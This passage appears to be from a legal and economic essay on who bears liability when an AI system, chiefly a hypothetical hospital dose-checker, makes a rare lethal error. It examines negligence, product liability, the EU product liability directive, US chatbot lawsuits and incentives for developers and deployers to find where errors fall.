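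Abungu concludes from this that judges should define duty by category. A developer would owe a duty covering any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) or malfunction of its autonomous agents. Suppose an agent that assigns operating rooms gives a heart patient too low a priority, and the patient dies. In a state where courts decide duty on the particular facts, the developer could argue that nobody would have anticipated this failure, and might win before trial. Under Abungu's rule, the case would continue, but the family would still have to prove breach and proximate cause under the existing rules.

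Abungu anticipates the objection that complex systems are unpredictable by nature, and replies that engineers chose the complexity. It is no excuse that they all made the same choice, since courts sometimes find a whole industry's custom careless. This argument works best where a simpler system could do the job, as with a dose-checker, which could realistically use hand-written rules. But no decision tree can do what a modern language model does, so for many agents the only alternative is not to build them. Where a simpler system would kill more patients, a developer has a good reason to prefer the less predictable one, and can present that reason to the jury when breach is at issue.

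The tort scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object that negligence liability for unforeseeable harm is unlikely to make anyone more careful. Abungu answers that compensation matters too, and that easing the duty test may push developers towards more transparent models. That push is probably weak if developers still expect to win on breach, and Abungu would leave the law on breach unchanged. Rane (2026) argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that humans can't instinctively predict harmful AI behaviour. If so, jurors have little experience to draw on when deciding what a developer should have expected, which is a reason to doubt Abungu's confidence in them.

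A general duty also doesn't settle who should pay. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that foreseeing AI failures as a class helps to establish a duty, but objects that this doesn't show how to divide fault among several parties. In the dose case, the developer, the hospital and the doctor could all foresee that the system would sometimes make mistakes.

*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes to base liability on the reason for the failure. It argues that there is a "foreseeability gap" because AI makes unusual and even unforeseeable errors, while the traditional categories of tort law assume foreseeability. Its approach would require developers to prioritize provenance, a traceable history of how they built the system. If such records showed that the dose-checker's developer had dropped most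 kidney patients from the training data to save time, the family could argue that this decision was careless.

In the dose case, however, the engineers found no reason for the error. Any rule based on reasons needs a default for such failures. If victims bear unexplained losses by default, a developer may be better off keeping poor records. Making the developer bear them gives it an incentive to keep good records and continue looking for the cause.

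### What a published error rate proves

If the dose-checker's developer publishes an error rate that implies about 100 deaths a year across the thousand hospitals using it, the developer can hardly claim that such deaths are unforeseeable. But a known death rate doesn't prove carelessness, or every car maker would be negligent. Herbosch argues that limitless improvement is neither feasible nor reasonable, because further training eventually costs more than it is worth. Herbosch also thinks a developer isn't automatically negligent if its system does worse than humans or competitors, since the system may be cheaper or reach people who would otherwise have nothing. A developer whose system matches human performance may still not have done enough, because the standard rises as AI improves.

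The error rate can still help the family, because they can use it to calculate the harm across all the hospitals. At $10 million a death, the expected harm is $1 million a year at one hospital and $1 billion at a thousand. Suppose an extra $50 million a year of testing would halve the error rate. It would prevent only $500,000 of harm a year at a single hospital, so no hospital is careless for declining to pay for it alone. But it would prevent $500 million a year across a thousand hospitals, so a developer that skips it fails Learned Hand's test. The family would struggle to prove that such testing existed and would have worked, since most of the evidence is inside the company.

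Even then, the family has to show that the missing precaution would have saved this patient. Selbst raises a similar problem for product liability: did the error come from the excessive error rate, or would a sound system have made it too? Suppose the developer carelessly skipped the testing, and its system makes 100 lethal errors a year instead of 50. If the better system's 50 errors would all have been among those 100, the chance that this patient would have lived is 50%. That isn't enough in negligence, because a claimant normally has to show that the patient would more likely than not have lived. But if the better system would have erred on different patients, this one would almost certainly have lived.

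If the developer later builds the better version, its engineers can run the dead patient's order through it to check whether the error recurs. If the system always gives the same answer to the same order, and the new version differs only by including the missing fix, the result is close to conclusive. If the answers vary, running the order many times will give a probability.

Publishing the rate may also protect the developer. Herbosch thinks developers must make clear to deployers that errors can occur, and a published figure partly meets that duty. The hospital must then decide whether relying on the system is reasonable.

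Some lethal errors will occur even after every precaution worth its cost has been taken, and under negligence law the victims bear the loss. Publishing the error rate discloses this remaining risk but does not make anyone liable for it.

### When the accident is the evidence

Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer carelessness from an accident alone when the victim can't explain how it happened. In the classic English case, from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a merchant's building onto a man in the street. Barrels rarely fall from buildings unless somebody has been careless, so the man didn't have to prove who had done what.

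One version of the doctrine requires the claimant to show that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks this requirement does little to separate careless AI developers from careful ones. He prefers a more flexible version, in which the test is whether accidents of this type ordinarily result from negligence by people in the defendant's position.

Whether a very rare error can be attributed to carelessness depends on how much more often careless developers' systems make it. Suppose careless developers built one in ten dose-checkers, and these pass lethal orders ten times as often as the others. If all the systems handle the same number of orders, the careless developers' systems account for 53% of the lethal errors, just enough to infer that such an error usually comes from carelessness. If they err only twice as often, they account for 18%, which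 is too little to support that inference.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to go further and adopt a behavioural malfunction doctrine in negligence, modelled on the rule that already lets a clear product failure stand as evidence of a defect. A claimant who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way would get to a jury without further evidence of breach. The jury could then find for the claimant, though it wouldn't have to. He offers two ways to define a malfunction, which courts could also combine:

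- The model behaved much as a human agent might, and in a way that would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a human did it, such as a crime or an intentional tort.
- The model violated a clear or concrete safety expectation held by its user or by third parties.

His main argument is that outsiders lack the expertise to challenge the leading AI companies. Many of the best independent experts used to work for these companies and may still own shares in them, and the organisations that test the models depend on the companies for access. Even a family with all the relevant documents might struggle to find someone willing to explain them to a jury.

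One objection is that Ramakrishnan's proposal amounts to strict liability in practice. The developer can still defend itself with evidence of care, but when a patient has died and the test results are complicated, a sympathetic jury may give that evidence little weight and make the developer pay anyway. The calculation above suggests a more basic objection. If careful developers' systems also make such errors, the error is weak evidence of carelessness, even if it is called a malfunction.

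The best reply is that the developer is usually the only party that could have kept better evidence. Abungu notes that courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof to defendants whose own conduct left the victim without evidence. In one of the cases cited, a 1970 California case, a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, so nobody could say how it happened. This supports shifting the burden to a developer that kept no logs, but it is much less help to a family suing a developer that kept full logs and searched them for weeks.

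It is unclear whether the dose case would count as a malfunction. Passing a lethal order by mistake isn't an intentional tort or, normally, a crime, so the family would have to rely on safety expectations. The patient surely expected the hospital's system to stop a lethal dose, but the hospital, if it had read the published error rate, expected the system to stop nearly all of them. If the court went by the hospital's expectation, a developer could weaken such claims by publishing its error rate, even if it hadn't tried to find out where the errors fall. If the court went by the patient's expectation, the case would reach the jury, and the developer would want to show that it had looked hard for a pattern. That would give developers some reason to look, although Ramakrishnan himself warns that the prospect of liability can also discourage them from investigating.

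## Whether a single wrong output makes an AI product defective

To win a product liability claim, the family must prove that the dose-checker was defective. The developer will reply that the hospital received the software it paid for, and that the software stopped hundreds of similar orders. American courts recognise manufacturing, design and warning defects, and a single wrong answer is hard to fit into any of them.

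### One bad unit in a good line

Courts have long treated unpredictable failures as manufacturing defects. A bottling plant fills millions of bottles, and a few have flaws in the glass that no inspection catches. When one explodes in a customer's hand, the bottler is liable, however good its inspections were and however rare such flaws are. The customer only has to show that the bottle differed from what the bottler meant to sell.

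It is hard to say what the bad unit is under this rule, though it seems to be the rule the family needs. Courts compare the product that caused the injury with the maker's design or with other units from the same line. The hospital's copy of the dose-checker is identical to those in the other 999 hospitals, and it hasn't changed since it stopped similar orders. If this copy is defective, they all are, which makes the flaw what lawyers call a design defect.

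The family's best answer is to treat each output as a unit. The model is then like a bottling plant, and its million decisions a year are like the bottles. A plant's designers also know that a few flawed bottles will get through, and courts don't excuse the bottler for that. The developer intended the system to hold every lethal order, and this decision departed from that intent.

One weakness of this argument is that the hospital bought one system, not a million separate decisions. Another is that the argument would apply to too many injuries. Car makers intend their cars to protect people in a crash, so every crash injury would count as a departure from the intended design, and courts would no longer need separate rules for design defects.

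A court could limit the argument to random errors, where the same design handles the same order correctly on most runs and wrongly on a few, much as a bottling line occasionally produces a bad bottle. If the system approves the fatal order every time, the error is part of the design. But under this limit, a developer could avoid strict liability by making the system deterministic, and the hospital could then no longer catch any errors by running an order twice.

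### A better design

For several decades, American manufacturers could be strictly liable for design defects too. The American Law Institute's 1998 text replaced this with a test of whether a reasonable alternative design was available. The test involves weighing risks and benefits, which the policy writer Dean Ball describes in the newsletter Hyperdimensional as more like negligence.

Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), argue that this test can get around the black-box problem because it doesn't depend on how the system reached its decision. The family would have to show what else the developer could have built, but wouldn't have to explain why the software passed the order.

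A hand-written rule that holds any order for this drug when a patient's kidneys are failing would have saved this patient. A fixed ceiling on doses wouldn't have, because the doctor ordered the usual dose. Suppose the rule sends a pharmacist 20,000 extra orders a year and each review costs $3, for a total of $60,000. The system's lethal errors cost the hospital's patients an expected $1 million a year. If a tenth of those errors involve this drug and failing kidneys, the rule prevents $100,000 of harm a year, and the design is defective without it. If only one in fifty do, the rule prevents $20,000, and the developer was right to leave it out.

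Nobody had those percentages before the death. Afterwards, the family's expert can always write a rule that would have stopped this order. The developer can reply that there are thousands of such rules, and a system with all of them would hold so many orders that pharmacists would start to skim them. A court has to judge the design over all the orders it handles, and it will probably look favorably on a system that has caught thousands of errors. The single wrong output shows that the risk was real, but it is weak evidence of whether a better design was available.

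Some states instead consider a product defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. California allows either test. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a California claimant who shows that the design caused the injury can require the maker to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This would help the family, because the developer has the data. The consumer test is less promising there because in 1994 the state's highest court limited it to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, and few patients know how often a dose-checker should err.

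### A warning that cannot name the case

Suppose the developer puts a notice on the login screen that the system is wrong once in 10,000 cases. The notice helps the hospital decide whether to buy the system, but a nurse can't tell from it which order to doubt.

An honest notice would give the hospital the error rate immediately, and the hospital would have trouble learning it any other way. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, points out that consumers could take a very long time to notice from experience that a product's risk was 2 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. A buyer who at first thinks the two rates equally likely, and then sees 10,000 cases without an error, should still put the chance of the higher rate at about 27%.

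Catching rare errors is expensive when the developer's warning doesn't identify where they are more likely. If a system is wrong once in 10,000 orders and each check costs $3, a hospital that rereads every order spends an average of $30,000 for each error it finds. If the developer could warn that the system is wrong once in 100 orders for patients on ten or more medicines, the hospital could check only those orders and spend an average of $300 per error.

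A claimant who sues over a missing warning must also show that the warning would have prevented the injury. If the hospital had known the error rate, it would almost certainly have used the system anyway, and the nurse would have given the same drug. A developer that leaves out the error rate therefore risks little in court. The family has a much better claim if the developer knew the system was less reliable for kidney patients and concealed it.

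Even so, developers may be reluctant to publish their error rates. Geistfeld notes that people tend to overestimate risks brought to their attention, so a careful developer that publishes its error rate may look more dangerous than a competitor that says nothing.

Chatbot companies often give a vaguer warning. *The Warning Label*, by the newsletter writer scenarica, describes OpenAI's response to the *Winters* lawsuit. The company answered that it hadn't built ChatGPT to take the place of doctors and other medical staff, and pointed to terms of use that warn people against relying on it alone for medical guidance. This warning applies equally to every medical answer, so it doesn't help a user identify the bad ones.

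### When nobody can find the fault

Sometimes a product fails so plainly that claimants don't have to identify the defect. Under the malfunction doctrine in the American Law Institute's 1998 text, a jury may infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and was not solely the result of other causes. In a typical case, a new car's brakes fail and the car then burns, leaving nothing to examine.

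The doctrine would help the family a good deal. The engineers' failure to find a bug would no longer defeat the claim, and the logs could help rule out other causes by showing that the system had the correct dose and kidney results. The family would still have to show that errors like this ordinarily result from a defect. Sound brakes don't fail in a new car, so a failure suggests a defect. But even a very good dose-checker may pass a lethal order once in ten million, and the developer will argue that its system is that good.

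The family could reply that toaster makers also know a few of their toasters will catch fire, and that this has never excused them. But a toaster that catches fire on its own usually has a physical fault that the others lack, even if the fire has destroyed the evidence. Under the malfunction doctrine, a claimant doesn't have to identify the fault, but the doctrine doesn't settle whether a wrong answer from an unaltered model is a fault. A court would probably let the jury decide if it treated each output as a unit. If it looked at the software as a whole, it probably wouldn't, unless the error was so crude that no sound system would make it, such as approving a thousand times the normal dose.

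### Whether American courts treat AI as a product

These tests apply only if the AI system is a product. The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app where users talk to chatbots that play characters, after her teenage son killed himself. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the product claims, arguing that the app was a service.

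Judge Anne Conway let the claims proceed. American courts generally don't treat ideas, words or information as products, and one had refused to apply strict liability to the text and pictures of the game Dungeons & Dragons. But in 2022 a Florida court had held that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product, in a suit claiming that it had distracted a driver who then hit someone. That claim was about the app itself, not ideas expressed in it. Conway made the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product for claims arising from defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it.

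The court made this early ruling on the assumption that Garcia's allegations were true. In July 2025 it refused permission for an immediate appeal, according to the National Law Review. The case then settled along with others in four states, and scenarica notes that no appeals court reviewed it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, groups the ruling with litigation over social media addiction, in which courts have also looked at how the software works and is designed.

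Under this approach, the dose-checker is probably a product. Passing an order releases a drug, as opening a valve releases a fluid, and hardly counts as expressing an idea. A chatbot's medical advice is harder to classify because the harmful output is text, which the developer will call information. The claimant would then have to sue over a design choice behind the text, such as the lack of a rule that refers questions about dangerous drugs to a pharmacist. The wrong answer would only be evidence of a design defect, and the claimant might again need to propose a better design.

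In February 2026, an order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together suits against OpenAI from around California. There are twelve, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, and at least five involve deaths. The National Law Review reports that the claimants accuse OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT without adequate safety testing and of giving it a "sycophantic design", meaning that it flatters users and agrees with them. Their complaint is about a general tendency rather than a rare error.

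Two other suits in California are closer to the dose case, though their claims are still only allegations. In one, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In the other, a man alleges that inaccurate advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

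OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In April 2026 a federal judge in California refused to pause another death case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, while similar state proceedings continued. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) shows that this decision was procedural and didn't address whether ChatGPT is a product.

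Abraham and Sharkey doubt that one answer will work for all AI. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on what the system does and what harm it causes. A dose-checker seems a good candidate for product liability, since it does one job and the hospital buys it much as it buys an infusion pump.

### The European directive

European legislators have largely settled that AI is a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product. Its preamble (*Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) specifically mentions AI systems and treats their developers as manufacturers, even if customers use the software through the cloud. The directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the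 deadline for member states to write it into their own law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Ball's 2025 claim that the European rules didn't apply to AI systems was true only of a separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission had decided to withdraw.

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and its preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. A chatbot developer may therefore argue, as in America, that a wrong answer is only information. Victims can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property that isn't used only for work. They can also recover for lost or corrupted data, unless the data is used even partly for work. They can't recover purely financial losses, such as those from bad tax advice.

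Under the directive's single test, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant doesn't have to propose a better design. The preamble refers to what the public at large is entitled to expect, so neither the hospital's knowledge of the error rate nor the patient's own hopes would decide the case.

Courts have to consider all the circumstances, including any ability of the product to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. This rule is strong for systems that keep learning, but it less clearly covers a fixed model whose behaviour was present from the start but had not been discovered.

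Another circumstance helps the family more. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, courts must take into account any failure to do so. The preamble gives the example of a smoke alarm, and the dose-checker is a similar product. This may be the family's strongest argument in either legal system, but it isn't conclusive. A court could decide that an alarm that misses one fire in ten million is as safe as the public is entitled to expect. The developer also gets some protection from a rule that the existence of a better product doesn't by itself make an older one defective.

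Publishing an error rate protects a developer less than it would in America. The preamble rules out avoiding liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects", and contracts can't limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. A licence that left the final decision to doctors protected a developer after the Alabama death, but under these rules it couldn't by itself defeat the family's claim.

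The preamble also allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The EU's top court had already applied this idea to pacemakers. If identical copies of software count as a series, a ruling against one hospital's copy of the dose-checker could apply to all thousand copies.

### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant who presents a plausible case can get a court order requiring the developer to disclose relevant evidence, if disclosure is necessary and proportionate. The developer can also be required to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it already has. A court could therefore order the dose-checker's developer to sort its known errors by type of patient, even if it had never done so before.

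If the developer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product is defective. It must also do so in three other situations:

- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. The preamble counts a failure to include legally required logging.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes.
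- Despite the disclosure, the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect, particularly because of technical complexity, but shows that a defect is likely. Machine learning can count as such complexity, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. In the dose case, the family could easily show that proof is difficult, since even the engineers found nothing. But they would still have to show that a defect is likely. More facts may not settle that, because both sides may agree on the error rate and on what happened to the patient, and disagree only about how much safety the public is entitled to expect. The family might do better to argue that passing a lethal dose is an obvious malfunction, but they would then face the same dispute as in America over whether the software resembles the bottle.

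### A known error rate with an unknown cause

Even if the dose-checker is defective, the developer can use the development-risk defence if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance. For software, the relevant period lasts as long as the developer can supply updates, so discoveries made after the sale can defeat the defence.

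The developer will point out that experts searched for weeks and never found out why the system passed the order. Whether this works as a defence depends on what the defect is. If the defect is the system's tendency to pass a lethal order occasionally, the developer could have discovered it, and in fact published how often it happens. If the defect is the approval of this patient's order, nobody knew about it beforehand, but testing that order would have revealed it.

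An English court faced a similar problem under the 1985 directive in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period no test could show which bags were infected. The judge held that the development risks defence was not available once the risk was known, even if nobody could identify the infected bags. He also found the infected blood defective because, although doctors knew of the risk, the public had not been told and was entitled to expect clean blood.

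On this reasoning, a developer that knows its error rate can't use the defence just because it doesn't know what causes the errors. The blood case was easier in one respect, because an infected bag is physically different from a clean one and the court could point to a bad unit. But that difference affects whether there is a defect, and the defence matters only after a court has found a defect.

The developer also has trouble making both of its arguments at once, because it would deny a defect by saying that everyone knew the system sometimes made mistakes, but to use the defence it would have to say that nobody could have known. The defence is more likely to succeed for a type of failure that no researcher had described at the time.

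Member states can exclude the defence. They may keep existing exclusions if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products under the 1985 directive. New exclusions must be proportionate, serve the public interest and cover only specific categories of product, and a state must wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion before adopting one. If a state excluded the defence for medical AI, a developer would have to pay even for harm from a defect that nobody could have discovered.

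## Which liability rules reward knowing where errors fall

System A costs society $600,000 a year and System B costs it $2.5 million, but a company choosing between them considers only the part it has to pay. That part depends on the liability rule, and some rules make System B cheaper for the company.

Suppose two AI systems sell at the same price and each handles 100,000 cases a year. System A makes 100 errors and flags 2,000 cases for review, including 90 of the cases with errors. System B makes 50 errors and flags nothing. Each review costs $50, and each error that gets through costs $50,000.

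### The two systems under three rules

A case flagged by System A has a 4.5% chance of being wrong and an expected harm of $2,250. Under negligence, a deployer is careless if it skips a $50 review of such a case, and reviewing all 2,000 costs $100,000 a year. It doesn't have to review the unflagged cases, because their expected harm is only about $5 each. System B's cases have an expected harm of $25 each, half the price of a review, so its deployer can skip every review and owe the 50 victims nothing. Choosing System B therefore saves a deployer $100,000 a year, even though it does five times as much harm as System A with its flagged cases reviewed.

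Strict liability on the deployer reverses this. With System A, the deployer spends $100,000 on reviews and pays $500,000 for the ten errors that get through. With System B, it pays $2.5 million. The deployer now bears the whole cost to society, so it prefers System A, which costs society less.

Placing strict liability on the developer instead can again favor System B. The deployer would pay for the reviews while the developer pays for the errors, so the deployer has no reason to review anything, and System A's flags go unused. System A's developer then pays $5 million for 100 errors, while System B's pays $2.5 million for 50. A developer in this position has an incentive to spend its money on lowering the error rate.

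| Rule | Who pays | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Deployer | $100,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability | Deployer, which controls the reviews | $600,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Strict liability | Developer, whose customers don't review | $5,000,000 | $2,500,000 |

Strict liability has a general advantage over negligence, Shavell explains in a survey of accident law, because a court applying negligence can demand only the precautions it can observe. It can't easily find out how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, so negligence law does little to make drivers check it. A strictly liable driver has a reason to check, because checking prevents accidents the driver would have to pay for. Looking for patterns in a system's errors is a similar precaution, but strict liability encourages it only if the party that pays for the errors can also act on the pattern.

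### Contracts, shared fault and the choice of System B

A contract can give customers, who control whether flagged cases are reviewed, a financial reason to review them. If they did, System A's developer would owe $500,000 a year instead of $5 million. It could offer customers $75 for each flagged case they review, which would cost $150,000 and leave it far better off than System B's developer. It would need a way to check that reviewers had read the cases and not just clicked through them. Alternatively, the licence could require a customer to reimburse the developer for any error in a flagged case that the customer didn't review.

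Contracts between developer and deployer help much less under negligence, because the victims pay for System B's errors and are usually not party to the contract. Sometimes, though, the victims are also the buyers. In Shavell's model, buyers who can observe the risk of each firm's product add the expected harm to the price when they compare products, and firms then take the right amount of care without any liability. Reviews and remaining errors cost $6 a case with System A, and errors cost $25 a case with System B, so a fully informed patient would pay up to $19 more per case for System A. A patient who knew only the error rates would choose System B. If buyers know only the average risk across all firms, they can't reward a safer one, and firms in the model take no care unless the law makes them liable.

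Courts can also divide the loss between developer and deployer. Leaving a flagged case unreviewed is careless, so a court could make the deployer pay part of the resulting harm. A share of just over 2% would make the $50 review worthwhile. With flagged cases reviewed, the developer of System A would pay only for the ten unflagged errors, or $5 a case, compared with $25 for System B. Its customers would pay an average of $1 a case for reviews, which the developer could cover with a discount and still keep most of its advantage.

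Shavell reaches a similar result for accidents that victims can help prevent. Full compensation leaves them no financial reason to be careful. If careless victims lose their claim and courts set the standards correctly, both sides take the right amount of care.

A court could also treat the choice of System B as careless in itself. Switching to System A would cost the deployer $100,000 in reviews and prevent $2 million of harm, so choosing System B fails Learned Hand's test. Causation would be easy to prove. System A with reviews lets only ten errors through, so at least 40 of System B's 50 victims would have escaped harm, and each victim's chance of escaping it would have been at least 80% on average. If all 50 won on that basis, the deployer would owe $2.5 million. In a product liability claim against System B's developer, the victims could present System A as the reasonable alternative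 design.

But the deployer can offer the appealing defense that it bought the system with half as many errors. To rebut it, the victims need figures on how well System A's flags work, and jurors have to accept that a system that errs more often can be safer. The victims' argument also fails if nobody has built System A.

### Paying to find the pattern

Suppose System B is the only system on the market. For $500,000, its deployer could commission a study that would identify 2,000 cases containing 45 of the 50 errors. Reviewing those cases would cost $100,000 and prevent $2.25 million of harm. The study is clearly worth doing, but whether the deployer benefits depends on what it is legally expected to know.

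| Rule | Deployer's cost without the study | Deployer's cost with the study |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $2,500,000 | $850,000 |
| Negligence, judged by what the deployer knew | $0 | $600,000 |
| Negligence, judged by what it should have found out | $2,250,000 | $600,000 |

If courts judge the deployer by what it actually knew, it is financially better off not commissioning the study, even if the study is free. It would have to spend $100,000 a year on reviews once it had the results, but it owes nothing if it never gets them.

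Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) analysed this problem for injurers who have no insurance and care only about their average costs. Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (2014) summarises the results. Under strict liability, injurers investigate as much as they should. Negligence does equally well if courts count a failure to investigate as carelessness, or if they expect the care that somebody with a worthwhile amount of information would take. Injurers investigate too little if the standard depends on what they actually know, and too much if courts expect the care of a fully informed person even where the information would have cost more than it was worth.

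American juries consider what a defendant knew or should have known, which resembles the last row of the table. But to prove what a deployer should have known, a victim would have to show what the study would have found, and somebody who has lost $50,000 won't pay $500,000 for a study. Unless many victims sue together, or the developer has already done the study, a court will probably judge the deployer by what it actually knew.

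The economic case for excusing unforeseeable accidents is that people won't guard against a harm they think impossible, however much they would have to pay for it. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997), a survey of the economic literature, adds two qualifications. People may know that an activity has many risks without being able to name them, as when somebody hands a child a loaded gun, and liability can discourage the activity. What people foresee also depends partly on the law, because those who must pay for unlikely harms have a reason to learn about them.

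Ben-Shahar therefore favours a doctrine of "expensive foreseeability", under which courts excuse only the risks that would have cost too much to anticipate. Courts would add the cost of discovering the risk to the cost of the precaution in Hand's formula. For System B, these costs total $600,000, which is less than the $2.25 million of harm, so the deployer would be liable for not looking. The developer of the dose-checker has a better excuse, because its engineers searched for weeks after the death and found no pattern.

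Expensive foreseeability requires courts to estimate how much it would have cost to find something nobody looked for, which is hard. Shavell makes a related criticism of the rule that excuses freak accidents. He argues that courts may struggle to tell which accidents people could have foreseen, and that the rule reduces the incentive to become informed.

Even under strict liability, a deployer may gain too little from the study to fund it alone if System B's cases are spread over many deployers. Suppose ten deployers handle 10,000 cases each. The study would save each of them $215,000 a year after the cost of reviews, so none would fund the $500,000 study alone if it stayed useful for only one year. The developer could commission it once and sell the flags to all ten. Strictly liable deployers would want to buy them, but deployers judged by what they knew would pay to avoid receiving them.

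Some legal scholars discussed by Ben-Shahar see the same problem when courts divide liability among manufacturers. Because safety research by one firm helps the others, these scholars suggest that putting full liability on the firm best placed to do the research may work better. Two other scholars, Ariel Porat and Alex Stein, propose "liability for uncertainty". When nobody can establish what caused an injury, the party that created that uncertainty, or had the best opportunity to prevent the uncertainty, would pay. This would give developers a strong reason to keep logs. For a developer that kept full logs and still can't explain an error, the rule could amount to strict liability, depending on whether a court thinks the developer could have done more.

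### What insurance adds

Bajtelsmit and Thistle add insurance to Shavell's problem. In their model, an injurer doesn't know whether an accident would do a little harm or a lot, but can find out for free before deciding how much to spend on care. Courts make no mistakes. Insurers charge exactly the expected loss, and they can observe how careful a policyholder is and whether it has investigated. The main change from Shavell's assumptions is that the injurer would pay to avoid risk.

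An injurer that investigates the danger can match its care to it, which lowers its average costs. But it may find that the danger is high and that its costs will rise. Suppose a company that hasn't investigated pays $1 million a year for care and insurance together. If it investigates, its yearly cost is equally likely to be $200,000 or $1.6 million. The average is $900,000, but a small company may well prefer the certain $1 million.

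The economists call this gamble classification risk. Under strict liability, if the company dislikes the gamble more than it values the average saving, it is better off not investigating. Without insurance, it would face the uncertain loss whether or not it investigated, so investigating would always be worthwhile. Insurance can therefore give a company a reason to remain ignorant.

Under a negligence rule, an injurer gains more from investigating a danger than society does, because an injurer who learns of the danger and takes due care no longer pays for the accidents that still happen. But under some versions of the rule, an insured injurer may prefer not to know. Insurance makes no difference if courts judge injurers by what they actually know, because any injurer, informed or not, can then meet the standard and owe nothing.

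A different insurance policy would solve the problem under strict liability. Every policyholder would pay the same premium, whatever its investigation revealed. Those that discovered they were dangerous and took the extra care would receive a rebate covering its cost. The insurer would pay large claims in full only if the policyholder had taken the extra care. In the dose case, the insurer would promise not to raise the premium if the developer found a group of high-risk patients, and would pay for the pharmacists to review those patients' orders.

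The model concerns how much harm an accident would do, not which cases a system gets wrong. Finding System B's pattern would benefit a strictly liable deployer, since it could spend $100,000 on reviews and avoid $2.25 million in damages. Classification risk matters more for an audit that might show a worse error rate than the insurer had assumed. In earlier work on how often accidents happen, Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that investigating always benefited the injurer if insurers couldn't tell who had investigated, but sometimes didn't if they could.

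An insured defendant's response to the threat of liability also depends on how much the defendant pays personally. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research which found that doctors rarely pay malpractice claims themselves and that victims typically recover no more than the policy limit. A claim may still cost doctors money when they renew their insurance, because insurers can raise premiums for policyholders with poor records.

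### Evidence that victims can use

When a company looks for its system's weak points, it creates documents that victims' lawyers can obtain. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits therefore discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks. Market pressure already discourages them from disclosing bad news. A developer can cite its research to show that it took care, but the same research may help a victim prove causation. It may also show that the developer knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation.

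Ramakrishnan expects the problem to be especially serious in AI. Regulators give makers of many other dangerous products a reason to test them and report the results, but he considers regulation of leading AI developers weak. Society also depends heavily on these developers to find the risks in their own systems. He concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse, and wants government bodies or independent experts to check that developers are investigating properly.

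This could happen with System A because each flag is a dated record that somebody had reason to doubt a particular case. If the deployer ignored the flag and a patient died, the family's lawyer would need little other evidence of carelessness. A lawyer suing over one of System B's errors would find no such record.

Neither negligence nor strict liability fully rewards a developer for learning where its system errs. Under negligence, a list of known weak points helps the victim prove breach. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't need to prove breach, but the developer gets no legal credit for having looked. It still benefits from preventing accidents, but if it finds a weakness it can't fix, it gains nothing and now has a document that could support a claim for punitive damages.

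Ramakrishnan sets out an argument for negligence by the legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, which is based on the information that litigation produces. To prove breach, victims have to investigate the defendant's procedures, its internal discussions and the precautions it rejected. Strict liability gives them less reason to investigate. What they uncover can harm the company's reputation and prompt regulators to act. Several empirical studies have found that the threat to reputation deters companies more than damages do. Research on American car recalls also suggests that private lawsuits directly helped to start some of them.

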